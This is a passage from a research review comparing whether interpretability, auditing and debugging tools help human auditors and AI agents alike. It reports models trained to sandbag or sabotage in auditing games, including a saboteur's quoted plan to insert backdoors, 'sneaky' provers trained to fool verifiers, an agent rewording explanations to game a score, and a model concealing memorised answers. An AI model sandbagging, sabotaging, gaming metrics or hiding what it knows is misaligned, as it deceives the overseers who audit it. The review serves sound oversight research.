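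Training helped most, although it is not an interpretability method. The auditors trained a model on one correct solution to a test and measured how much the model's score rose. This exposed Cedar, but some benign models also improved, including Baobab, which gained 10 points on the science test. The team ran out of time to train Yew at all, or to train Oak on a security task. When the researchers trained Oak on one after the game, its score rose by about 35 points, which they think would have convinced the auditors.

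The researchers tried sparse autoencoders only after they knew the answers. Cedar and Oak had more active features related to errors, hedging and refusal than the original model. However, the original model's most active feature on the tests concerned refusing unethical requests, even though the model had refused nothing. An auditor could have mistaken that for sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues could not agree whether the autoencoders would have helped. Nobody appears to have run a controlled experiment in which people audited a language model with and without a sparse autoencoder.

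Automated scoring of transcripts was much more useful in the sabotage game, where the human auditor, Sam Bowman, classified all five models correctly. Bowman plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits. Treutlein and colleagues report that a score for bizarre behaviour was especially useful, because many of the high-scoring transcripts contained sabotage. The saboteurs made no attempt to hide, so their transcripts contained evidence that scoring could detect. No method of sorting transcripts could have helped with Cedar, because none of its transcripts contained such evidence.

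Even this auditor missed an easy clue during the game. When given the opening "The next time I'm deployed," one saboteur continued with "I plan to sabotage Anthropic by inserting vulnerabilities and backdoors." Like the AuditBench agents, Bowman used text completion too little.

### What people felt and what they got right

Asking people whether a tool helped is much easier than testing them, but may not show whether it did. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate explanations from 1 to 7 and found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct predictions. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. People gave the combined explanations some of the highest ratings, yet these raised their accuracy on income data by only 0.3 points.

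People can also feel more confident in a model without following it more closely. In the first apartment experiment, people rated their confidence in the simple, visible formula a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than their confidence in the hidden eight-feature model, but they did not follow the formula's predictions any more closely. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not find this small difference in confidence again when they repeated the experiment with lower prices.

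Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts produced by LIME, by highlighting methods and by other tools, with and without a commentary written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the commentary raised people's sense of understanding by 0.35 points and their trust in the system by 0.26. People with the least experience of such charts gained most. The experiment did not measure whether anyone actually understood the systems better.

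An auditor's trust should fall when the model is faulty, so a rise in trust is not necessarily good. Truss and colleagues found that trust rose in all seven of their scenarios. A fluent commentary on a faulty model could therefore make an auditor less suspicious. Repeating the design of Adebayo's experiment with such commentaries could test this.

Explanations improve people's performance in some settings. Truss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a positive effect overall, as well as experiments in which highlighted images helped experts find manufacturing defects and read medical scans. The experts in those experiments used a model's help to judge a product or a patient. An auditor has to judge the model itself, and the same tools may not help with that.

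In the sandbagging game, the auditors also erred in the other direction. They trusted prompting, which misled them, and distrusted the probe that was right about Cedar. If asked during the game which tool was most useful, they would probably have given the wrong answer.

### The same tools with agents

Several of these tools, or close relatives of them, have also been through tests with agents.

| Tool | Result with people | Result with agents | Same direction? |
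|---|---|---|---|
| Search of training data | Winning teams found the planted documents | Key to winning the same game | Yes |
| Plain text completion | Auditor missed a clue in the sabotage game | Most runs ignored it; no uplift | Yes, both underused it |
| Scored or summarized transcripts | Helped against overt saboteurs; misled in the sandbagging game | Helped with some behaviours in AuditBench, hindered with others | Mixed for both |
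| Sampling the user's turn | No help in the sandbagging game | Large uplift in AuditBench, but only with scaffolding | No, but the targets differed |
| Gradient-based highlighting | Raised some doubt about a faulty model, but no rejection | Small gains in Pando | Roughly, weak for both |
| Sparse autoencoders | Tried only after the sandbagging game; inconclusive | Little or no benefit in AuditBench, Pando and CHIVE | Unknown |

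None of the agent experiments described so far tested anything comparable to deception probes, TCAV or feature-synthesis tools. Like a deception probe, AuditBench's steering towards honesty starts from a contrast between honest and dishonest text. But steering changes the model's replies, so its poor results are weak evidence about a probe that only reads activations.

The disagreement over sampling the user's turn may have nothing to do with whether a human or an AI was auditing. The AuditBench model that favours Anthropic researchers was trained on conversations with such researchers, so it could reproduce their messages. Cedar was trained to imitate a weaker model's answers, and Taylor and colleagues suggest that it may have had no concept of itself as underperforming. An AI agent would probably have learned as little from the user messages Cedar wrote as the human auditors did.

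Training-data search has the best evidence, because people and agents used it on the same target, though nobody measured its uplift for people.

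## Can an AI stand-in predict which explanations will help people?

Several research teams have given the same explanations to people and to AI systems and compared how much the explanations helped each. These experiments are the most direct evidence on transfer, although few involve auditing. Most aim to save money by using simulated users, models that take people's place in studies of whether explanations are useful. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) ran 24,560 versions of such a study with the small model GPT-4o-mini for about seven dollars. According to the paper, simulated users do not replace people but can show which studies with people are worth paying for. That works only if the explanations that help the model most also help people most.

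### An algorithm trained on what people see

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained an ordinary machine-learning algorithm, rather than a language model, on the information a participant would see, together with the right answers, and tested it on new questions. They called the method SimEvals and checked it against people on three tasks.

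The researchers took a model that predicts incomes and, in some versions of its training data, replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with the average age, 38. In one task, a small audit, participants had to say whether a given version had this fault. In another, they had to say whether increasing one feature of a case would increase the model's prediction. Twenty people saw each type of explanation. They answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions.

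Besides LIME, the explanations included SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features that contributed to it, and GAM, a model whose prediction is the sum of one curve per feature. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Task | Explanation | Algorithm | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect faulty training data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
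| | Model's prediction only | 67.3% | 40.7% |
| Predict the effect of a change | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |

The large differences between explanations in the algorithm's results also appeared in people's results. SHAP and GAM were best for both the algorithm and people on the first of these tasks, and LIME was best for both on the other. The third task repeated part of Hase and Bansal's experiment, and the algorithm did best with LIME, as their participants had.

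Small differences between the algorithm's scores were less reliable. When predicting the effect of a change, the algorithm did 4.6 points better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did 7.2 points worse. With 20 people in each group, the human difference could easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues warn that small differences in the algorithm's scores may not apply to people.

SimEvals is close to a static evaluation, because a high score means only that the explanation contains the answer in a form that an algorithm can learn to extract. People who saw SHAP plots of the faulty data still got a third of their answers wrong. But the method is useful for ruling out ways of presenting data. For example, the algorithm did poorly when it saw only a few data points at a time, so the researchers showed people plots of 1,000 points.

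### Fourteen models and five human studies

A language model can take part in a study more like a person, by reading the instructions and answering the questions without special training. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) adapted five published human studies and gave them to 14 multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. It compared the models' rankings of the explanations with people's using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

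| Task | Average correlation | Models with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Learn a rule from explained examples | 0.71 | 1 of 14 |
| Judge incomes with an AI's advice | 0.67 | 0 of 14 |
| Rate interest in a recommended film | 0.76 | 0 of 14 |
| Improve a classifier by editing its training data | 0.57 | 2 of 14 |
| Rate plans for getting a loan approved | 0.51 | 0 of 14 |

The loan figure measures something slightly different, namely whether models, like people, were less willing to follow plans that required bigger changes.

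These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because three of the tasks compared only three conditions. Three conditions can be ranked in six ways. One matches the human order exactly and two more have a correlation of 0.5 with it, so a random ranking has a positive correlation half the time. Exact matches are more informative, and about two of the 14 models would get one by chance. Eight models matched the human order on the teaching task, six on improving a classifier and four on judging incomes. All three counts are above chance, but the models have much in common, so they aren't 14 independent tests.

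Improving a classifier is the task most like an auditor's work. In the original study, 70 healthcare professionals did best with a display that combined information about the data and the model, next best with information about the data alone, and worst with information about the model alone. The rankings from Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each had a correlation of −0.5 with this order, although both models matched people's order exactly on the other two tasks with three conditions. The test may have been too coarse to rank explanations well. The models' changes were scored on only 116 patients, and in a sample of the responses, almost half of the improvements came from classifying one more patient correctly.

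More capable models were not always better stand-ins. GPT-5 mini had the highest overall correlation, 0.88, compared with 0.71 for GPT-5.5 and 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.8. In one task, people had to identify someone's profession from a short biography, with or without an AI's advice. The models did this so well unaided that explanations could hardly help them, and Kenny and colleagues left the task out of their main results. A tool that helps people with a task AI already does well will look useless in a test with simulated users.

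### When a ranking survives

A stand-in can be wrong about every score and still put the explanations in the right order. Kenny and colleagues compare it to two badly calibrated thermometers that still agree on which of two rooms is warmer. Suppose people score $p_A$ with explanation A and $p_B$ with explanation B, and the model's scores are $m_A = p_A + e_A$ and $m_B = p_B + e_B$, where $e$ is the model's error as a predictor of people. Subtracting one from the other gives

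$$m_A - m_B = (p_A - p_B) + (e_A - e_B)$$

Any error that both scores share cancels out. The order is therefore safe whenever the errors differ by less than the human scores do:

$$|e_A - e_B| < |p_A - p_B|$$

Suppose people score 70 with A and 60 with B. If the model's errors are +15 and +20, it scores 85 and 80, and the order stays the same. If they are +15 and +27, it scores 85 and 87, and the order is reversed. The order is certain to stay the same when the errors differ by less than the human scores do. It can also stay the same when they differ by more, because errors can exaggerate a real difference. With errors of +27 and +15, the model scores 97 and 75, which is the right order even though the errors differ by 12 points and the human scores by only 10.

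In the SimEvals results, the algorithm correctly predicted that LIME would help people predict the effect of a change, but wrongly predicted that SHAP would too. Its score was higher than people's by 30.3 points with LIME, 23.5 with SHAP and 11.7 with no explanation. People scored 20.8 points higher with LIME than with no explanation, and the algorithm overstated that benefit. People scored 7.2 points lower with SHAP than with no explanation, but SHAP appeared to help because the algorithm's overestimate was 11.8 points larger with SHAP than with no explanation.

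A stand-in should therefore be most reliable when one explanation is much better for people than another. Kenny and colleagues tested this on 26 pairs of conditions from four of the human studies. The larger the difference between people's scores in the two conditions, the more of the 14 models put the pair in the right order, with a correlation of 0.54. But researchers who use a stand-in usually don't know how large that difference is.

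Running an agent thousands of times doesn't make the result any more likely to hold for people. With 300 responses, the models recovered about 97% of the comparisons in their own full results, so their rankings were stable. But more responses reduce only the random variation in $m$ and don't change $e$.

The condition also implies that an AI stand-in should be better at comparing two short readouts than at comparing a short one with a long one. If a model reads every tool's output better than people do, by roughly the same amount, that advantage mostly cancels out when the tools are compared. But a model reads a 10,000-word readout as easily as a ten-word one, and a person doesn't, so the stand-in's errors for those two tools will be far apart.

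### Effects that people did not show

Researchers in psychology and other social sciences have tested simulated participants on a much larger scale. Hullman, Broska and colleagues review this work in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026). In the largest comparison, of 156 experiments, language models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. However, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people.

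If both figures applied to the same model, a significant result from a simulation would be worthless as evidence, because it would be about as likely whether or not people had shown the effect. Both figures are maximums across several models, so a typical model may do better. Some of the missing human effects may also be real, but the original studies were too small to detect them. But the review reports that models overestimate the size of human effects, which would make some negligible ones look important. A team that screens explanations on simulated users should therefore expect that many of the explanations that seem helpful in simulation won't help people.

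Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways of using simulations. In heuristic validation, researchers show that a model matched people in one setting and then trust it in a related one. They consider this good enough for exploring ideas, but not for confirming them, because nothing rules out a systematic error in the new setting. Statistical calibration uses some human data from the new setting to correct the model. In its simplest form, the estimate of people's average score is

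$$\hat{p} = \bar{m}_{\text{all}} + (\bar{p}_{\text{shared}} - \bar{m}_{\text{shared}})$$

where "shared" refers to the questions that both people and the model answered. If the model averages 85 on 5,000 questions, and on 200 of them it averages 84 while people average 68, the estimate for people is 85 − 16 = 69. The correction removes the model's average error as long as the shared questions are representative. It saves much human effort only if the model finds the same questions hard that people do.

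Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, illustrate how a model can rank conditions much as people do and still be a poor substitute for them. They used a human study in which people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. The answers varied in subject and in how certain the AI sounded, for 15 combinations in all. Qwen 2.5 72B put these combinations in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.87, but its reliance rates were off by 31 percentage points on average.

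Most of that correlation probably comes from the wording. People relied on confident answers more than 80% of the time and on hesitant ones less than 15% of the time, and such a large difference is easy to predict. The differences between subject areas were much smaller. For example, people relied on confident answers 90% of the time in mathematics and 83% in law. Mistral Small, the model with the smallest errors in its reliance rates, was wrong about such differences by 8.3 points on average. Assuming no difference between subject areas would have given an error of only 4.6 points. Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the study with new people would have given an error of about 3.5 points. The models tested were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and the strongest current models might do better.

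### More confidence, little more accuracy

Language models can also explain their own answers, and an auditor may want to know whether these explanations help predict what the model will do next. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested this with people and AI judges. The 28 human participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether all birds can fly, and predicted its answer to a variation, such as whether some birds can fly. They did this with and without GPT-4's explanation.

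People answered 61.4% of questions correctly without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference that could easily be chance on 700 questions. Their confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. In a wider set of tests that also covered explanations from other models, a weaker AI judge gained about 30 points and a stronger one about 15. Explanations seemed to help both people and AI judges, but a researcher who tested only the judges would have expected people to benefit far more than they did.

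The difference may be partly due to the scoring. The AI judges could decline to guess when they thought they had too little information, but people had to guess every time. Before seeing any explanations, the weaker judge was right only 40.5% of the time on one group of yes-or-no questions. Random guessing would get about 50%, which suggests that declining counted as a mistake. Explanations may have raised this judge's score partly by making it more willing to guess.

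An AI judge agreed with a person's prediction on the same question about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. It was therefore a poor guide to what individual people would think, with or without explanations.

People's written reasons help explain why they gained so little. People predicted well when the explanation stated a rule that applied directly to the new question. When the new question changed a condition that the explanation didn't mention, they had to guess. Sometimes a persuasive detail misled them. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this example to show how people could switch from a right prediction to a wrong one.

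### Writing for a small model and a hurried person

Researchers can also test transfer with a prover-verifier game. They train a model to write for an AI reader, then check whether its text has become easier for people to judge too. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems.

They first trained a model only to get the right answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on less optimized ones, according to OpenAI's summary.

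The game adds a much smaller model, the verifier, which learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The large model, the prover, earns a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on a mixture that includes the latest solutions, so it learns to catch the tricks that fooled the previous one. Ideally, the verifier would accept every helpful solution (completeness) and reject every incorrect one (soundness).

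Over the rounds of training, hurried people became better and faster at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these were as easy to judge as the model's solutions before training, and more of them were correct. The sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge, as they had for the small model, though the result for people came from a pilot study with design flaws. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that the effects on the small model carried over to people. This suggests that hurried people and small models share some weaknesses, at least on short mathematical arguments.

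The transfer depended on how the researchers set up the game. In one variation, they rewarded the prover only for being convincing, whether or not it was right. The verifiers still became somewhat harder to fool, but people did not get better at judging the solutions, though this result also comes from a flawed pilot. So text can improve by an AI reader's standard without improving for people.

The verifier's size mattered too. Training worked when the verifier had been trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. It became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller than that range. A verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard to follow, since training with a verifier that can follow anything doesn't push the prover to be clear. This agrees with the biography task, where the models were too good to need explanations.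 A weak model may therefore be a better substitute for a hurried person than the best model available.

The helpful prover's solutions were clearer, but it solved fewer problems than the model trained only for right answers. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) propose to avoid this by leaving the solver alone and training a second model to translate its solutions into a form that is easy to check. An investigative tool could likewise produce one version of its output for an agent and a translated version for a person.

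### When an AI marks human explanations

Researchers can also use an AI in place of a human reader to compare explanations written by people with those written by AI systems. Parkhamchuk and Payne tried this in 2026 with the labels of sparse-autoencoder features. Three kinds of author explained the same 27 features of a small Gemma model. Human experts could test their own prompts and steer the model, and an AI agent had similar tools. Delphi, a standard program for labelling features, gave a language model some texts that activate the feature and prompted it once for an explanation.

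Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the explanations. In the detection test, where guessing would score 50%, it read an explanation and predicted which sentences would activate the feature. In the fuzzing test, it predicted which highlighted words would activate the feature. The embedding test instead compared numerical representations of the explanation and the sentences.

| Author of the explanation | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
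|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |
| Agent with tools | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Delphi, in one attempt | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |

The experts did only slightly better than chance on detection. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts' explanations were still more accurate than Delphi's, but scored poorly because they were careful. The texts that activate a feature most strongly often share an obvious pattern, but more than 98% of activations are weaker and much messier. Delphi described the obvious pattern, while the experts also tried to cover the rest, which required qualifications that were hard for the marker to apply.

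For one feature, Delphi's whole explanation was "The phrase 'so far'", and it scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's explanation, which scored 59%, was that the feature responds to "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and to "to" in "to date". Under both explanations, the feature should respond to any sentence containing "so far". Unless the test included many sentences with the other phrases that failed to activate the feature, the marker must have applied the longer explanation poorly. The near tie on the embedding test is also consistent with this, because that test doesn't require a model to apply the explanation as a rule.

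Other explanations lost marks because they described a feature's effect on the model's next word, which gives the marker little help in recognising the sentences that activate the feature. About 15% of the features that Parkhamchuk and Payne examined are easier to understand by this effect than by the text that activates them. For one of these, an expert's explanation that the feature anticipates a word related to applications scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the preceding text scored 85.5%. An auditor who wants to know what the model is about to do might still prefer the expert's explanation.

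The scoring also changed how the agent worked. The agent had a steering tool for testing what a feature does to the model's output, but rarely used it because the results did not improve its score. In one run, it reworded an explanation 45 times to gain two percentage points and did no further investigation. A simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the best-scoring one scored higher than both Delphi and the agent. This is a small example of Ngo's warning that a metric can mislead the people working to improve it.

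Nobody tested whether the experts' explanations help people more. Parkhamchuk and Payne call them better by criteria they chose themselves, and the experts may have misunderstood some features. The marker may still be right about some readers. The agent in AuditBench is also Claude Haiku 4.5, so a short label that this model can apply easily may be more useful to it, even if a person would learn more from the longer label.

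### When published human work is the answer key

Other researchers treat the human explanation as correct and score an AI on how well it matches. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, did this for circuits, sets of model components that together carry out a task. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 used the logit lens and other tools to study each component of six circuits that researchers had already explained in published papers. GPT-5 then judged which of the published explanations the agent's explanations matched.

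The agent did fairly well, but Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to distrust the comparison. Some of the published explanations were doubtful. One paper described a component as attending to the previous word in the text. When the team checked this on 150 ordinary texts, the component attended most to the previous word only 42% of the time. An agent that noticed this would lose marks because its correct answer differed from the published one.

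Claude had also memorized at least one of the papers. When asked about a well-known circuit without any experiments, it listed the components and their roles. It never mentioned during the investigation that it recognised the circuit, so its results looked like discoveries. To test how much it relied on memory, the researchers scrambled the experimental results to different degrees. Its accuracy fell sharply once more than 70% of a result was noise, so it was also using the evidence.

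The scores also didn't reflect how the agent reached its conclusions. It made about 14 tool calls per component and tested its ideas on new sentences, yet it scored no better than a single prompt containing a fixed set of results. Haklay and colleagues regard the extra testing as a real advantage that the comparison can't measure. It would matter to a human auditor, because an explanation that has passed several tests is safer to act on. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports that agents are weakest at testing. Strong models usually proposed sensible explanations, but often failed to plan or run the experiments needed to confirm them. The paper recommends using agents to assist human researchers, and leaving failed experiments visible for people to review.

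Haklay and colleagues also tried a measure that needs neither a human answer key nor an AI judge. Swapping the weights of two components that do the same job should hardly change the model's output, so a good explanation should group interchangeable components together. They scored each grouping from −1 to 1, with higher scores for groups whose members are more interchangeable with one another than with components outside the group. On the five circuits they tested this way, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18. The experts beat the agent's average on every circuit, though by only 0.01 on one of them. The measure covers only the grouping, not the wording of the explanations.

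## Do the same tools help people and AI agents review and debug code?

Code is a good place to compare people and AI agents because the same tests can check a repair made by either. Researchers had also tried several debugging tools with programmers long before AI agents were given them. One of the most studied is fault localisation, which ranks parts of a program by how likely they are to contain the bug.

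### How to rank suspicious lines

Fault localisation often starts from a program's tests. Software records which lines each test executes, and a line becomes suspicious if failing tests execute it more often than passing tests do. Suppose $f$ of the $F$ failing tests and $p$ of the $P$ passing tests execute a line. A method called Tarantula gives the line the score

$$\frac{f/F}{f/F + p/P}$$

A line that only failing tests execute scores 1, and a line that every test executes scores 0.5.

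*Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a function that should return the middle of three numbers, x, y and z, but in one case returns y instead of x. Suppose such a function passes five tests but fails on the inputs 2, 1, 3, where it returns 1. The lines that the failing test executes might score as follows.

| Line | Failing tests that execute it | Passing tests that execute it | Score |
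|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether y < z | 1 of 1 | 5 of 5 | 0.50 |
| Check whether x < y | 1 of 1 | 3 of 5 | 0.63 |
| Check whether x < z | 1 of 1 | 2 of 5 | 0.71 |
| Return y (should return x) | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 | 0.83 |

The faulty line has the highest score. But a passing test with the inputs 3, 3, 5 also executes it, and gets the right answer because x and y are equal. Anyone who looks at the line still has to work out that it fails only when y is smaller than x.

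### Programmers with a ranked list

Parnin and Orso (2011), in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, tested Tarantula with graduate students, who had 30 minutes to fix each of two bugs. One bug made a square block in a version of Tetris rise when the player tried to rotate it. The other made a program that reads XML files wrongly report that two tags did not match. In the main experiment, 24 students used Tarantula's ranked list for one bug and ordinary debugging tools for the other.

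Students averaged 12 minutes 42 seconds on Tetris with the list and 14 minutes 14 seconds without it. They were also about two minutes faster with the list on the XML program, but neither difference was statistically significant. The list clearly helped only the ten students who fixed both bugs. On Tetris, those with the list took 8 minutes 51 seconds, and those without it took 14 minutes 28 seconds. Parnin and Orso chose these students by their results, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison planned in advance.

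In a follow-up with ten more students, they moved the faulty Tetris line from 7th place to 35th for half the group, and the faulty XML line from 83rd to 16th. Neither change made a significant difference. An experiment this small could easily have missed one, but the rankings may also have mattered little because many students skipped around the list, looking for lines that fitted their own theory of the bug. Four of the students with the worse Tetris ranking reached the right function through a different line, which was ranked third.

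Of ten students who clicked on the faulty line, only one then stopped using the list, and the others continued for another ten minutes on average. In terms of the formula for an audit as a series of probes, the list showed the students the evidence, but they were slow to form the right hypothesis from it.

The list may still have improved the repairs. Several students without it stopped the block from rising but didn't correct the cause, a wrong setting for the number of ways a square can turn. No student who used the list for the repair left that setting wrong.

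Five years later, *“Automated Debugging Considered Harmful” Considered Harmful* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2016) reported much better results. In this study, 36 professional programmers each tried to fix four of 16 real bugs in large Java programs.

| Position of the faulty line in the list | Bugs fixed | Average time per successful fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 5th | 98% | 11 minutes |
| 6th to 10th | 94% | 16 minutes |
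| No list | 77% | 26 minutes |

Xia and colleagues made up the lists by putting the faulty line where they wanted it and filling the other places with random lines that the tests had executed. The fault was therefore always among the ten lines shown, whereas Tarantula had ranked the XML fault 83rd. The experiment shows that a good list helps professionals, but it doesn't show that existing methods can produce one.

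The professionals also had no description of the bug, only a failing test and the passing ones. Parnin and Orso's students knew that a square block rotated wrongly, so they could look for lines that mentioned rotation. A list of locations should help more when an auditor has fewer other clues.

Nearly all the professionals used the list with a debugger. They set breakpoints, which pause a program at chosen lines, on the first few suggestions and inspected the variables there. One bug came from dividing a whole number by two and discarding the fraction. All three programmers with the accurate list fixed it, while all three without a list failed. One of those without a list had suspected a loss of precision but couldn't tell which of the many calculations caused it.

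Xia and colleagues also describe an experiment by Xie and colleagues in which fault localisation made students slightly worse at finding bugs. The programs were 17 to 500 lines long, so the students may not have needed help finding the part with the bug.

Researchers have tested at least one localisation tool on both people and a simulated user. *Enlightened Debugging* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes this tool, which revises its suggestions using the programmer's feedback. The tool helped a simulated user on 1,807 faults and 24 people on four faults. Four faults are too few to show whether the simulation could predict which faults people would find easier with the tool.

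### The same kind of list for agents

Repair programs used suspiciousness scores before language models could write code. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) gives GenProg as an example. GenProg tried many small edits and kept those that did well on the tests, so it needed a way to pick where to edit.

A language-model agent can read a bug report and search the code itself. *AutoCodeRover* (2024) describes an early one, which ran on GPT-4. The agent was tested on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from Python projects, mostly bug reports, with hidden tests to check whether each repair works. It resolved 57 issues on its own and 66 when given a list of the five most suspicious methods (named blocks of code). But the version with the list could also run tests on its repairs and try again, so the list may account for only part of the improvement.

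The agent used the list selectively, as Parnin and Orso's students had. For one database bug, it ignored the method ranked first and looked up those ranked third and fifth, which fitted the bug report better. The developers had fixed the bug in one of these two. Without the list, the agent had looked up two classes that the bug report mentioned only in an example.

Newer agents have gained little from such lists. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Shi, Yang and Chen (2026) tested six localisation methods based on language models. They gave the resulting lists to agents running on three inexpensive models, which made 18 combinations of method, model and benchmark. Success fell in 17 combinations, by at most 4.45 percentage points, and rose by 0.4 points in the other. None of these changes was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Without a list, the agents opened a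 file that needed changing in 89% to 99% of cases, and the lists mostly helped them open it sooner.

Part of this study resembles the experiment with professionals, as both used Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, and gave the auditor a failing test. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the agents' models, fixed about 74% of the bugs unaided, close to the professionals' 77%, so the two had similar room for improvement. Having the fault among the first five lines raised the professionals' success by 21 points, but when the first location on a list was correct, the success of agents on the three models changed by only −2.5 to +1.2 points.

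The comparison is not exact, because Xia and colleagues chose bugs of moderate difficulty and listed single lines, while the agents worked on all 854 bugs and received whole methods. The professionals also had roughly 45 minutes per bug, while the agents could take up to 250 steps. Still, the difference in uplift is large and the opposite of what Greenblatt's argument about effort would suggest, since the agents could easily do the extra searching and the people were short of time.

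The agents did use fewer tokens on the repair in 16 of the 18 combinations, but producing the list also took tokens, and in 13 combinations it took more than the agents saved. Programmers who receive a list don't spend their own time producing it, so the tokens it takes matter less to them.

Some lists contained no correct file, which harmed some agents much more than others. Agents often started with a file from these lists, but many later found the right one. Agents running on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite recovered least often, in 35% to 49% of such cases on Defects4J, while those on the other two models recovered in at least 82%.

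Scores for localisation accuracy can also mislead. Shi and colleagues compared successful repairs of the same bug by the same model and found that they changed different lines in about two fifths of cases. A location can therefore count as wrong even though an auditor could repair the program there. A correct location also doesn't guarantee a correct repair. When people checked 78 AutoCodeRover repairs that had passed the tests, they judged only 51 correct, although nearly all the others changed the same methods as the developers had.

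### Explanations instead of locations

Parnin and Orso's students wanted to know what values the variables had and why a line was on the list. An earlier tool called Whyline answered questions like these. A programmer could click on a blue rectangle and ask why it was blue, and Whyline would show the lines of code that made it blue. Parnin and Orso report that, in a study with 20 people, those using Whyline finished twice as fast as those using an ordinary debugger.

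Smytzek and colleagues gave agents a similar explanation. Their software compares failing and passing runs and lists up to ten differences in the order they occurred. For the function that returns the middle number, an informative entry would be that y was smaller than x when the failing run reached the faulty line. Smytzek and colleagues call the list a cause chain but don't verify that one difference caused the next.

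They compared it with other evidence on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite. The agent in the table is mini-SWE-agent, which works only through typed operating-system commands. It ran on Qwen3.5 27B, an open model.

| Evidence added to the issue | Issues resolved, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| None | 118 |
| Cause chain from another issue | 119 |
| Only the locations in the cause chain | 125 |
| Ten most suspicious methods | 126 |
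| Failing tests and their output | 150 |
| Cause chain in random order | 150 |
| Cause chain | 198 |
| Cause chain and test output | 234 |

The figures for no evidence and for the cause chain are averages of three runs. Repeated runs with the same evidence differed by up to seven issues, so the gain of eight from the ranking could be mostly chance. The gain from the cause chain was 80. The chain also helped an agent that already had a ranking and could run the tests itself. With Claude Haiku 4.5, that agent resolved 268 issues, up from 133.

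These gains depend on having a good test. Smytzek and colleagues computed the cause chains from the project developers' tests and used the same tests to judge whether a repair worked. A programmer with only a bug report would first have to write a test that reproduces the failure. The output of these tests gave mini-SWE-agent only 40% of the benefit of the cause chain, so most of the gain came from comparing the runs.

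Shi and colleagues also gave agents information derived from the correct repairs, and found that explanations could help more than locations. Depending on the benchmark, naming the exact functions or classes to change raised agents' success by 1.9 to 4.6 points, while describing the cause without naming the location raised it by 2.7 to 7.0 points. On the benchmark with the largest repairs, the location helped slightly more than the cause. When the researchers removed clues about the location from the bug reports, the benefit of naming the right file rose from 0.8 to 4.0 points. This supports the idea that the professionals gained so much from their lists partly because they had no description of the bug.

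A language model can also write the explanation. In *SHERLOC* (Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026), one model investigates the code and passes its findings, including the suspected cause and a suggested repair, to another agent. Agents without these findings used about half their turns looking for the fault. The average success rate rose by 4.4 points when agents received the findings, across ten combinations of model and agent software.

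The weaker models gained most. One went from 44.7% to 54.0%, while a much stronger one, MiniMax-M2.5, lost four to five points. In Parnin and Orso's experiment, only the strongest students gained. This difference may come more from the tools than from whether people or agents used them. SHERLOC's diagnosis already contains much of the reasoning a weak auditor would struggle with, but someone reading a ranked list has to do all of it themselves.

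A wrong diagnosis of the issue an agent is working on can mislead it. Tamoyan and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 the correct repair and had it rate each diagnosis. In one setting, highly rated diagnoses raised the agents' success rate from 74.8% to 80.4%, and the rest lowered it from 38.5% to 31.3%. A diagnosis or cause chain from a different issue made almost no difference, apparently because agents disregard evidence that is obviously about something else.

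Explanations of how a failure arises therefore helped both people and agents. The sizes of the benefits can't be compared, because the Whyline study measured time and the agent studies counted repairs. None of these studies gave people a cause chain or a SHERLOC diagnosis, though a programmer could read either in a few minutes.

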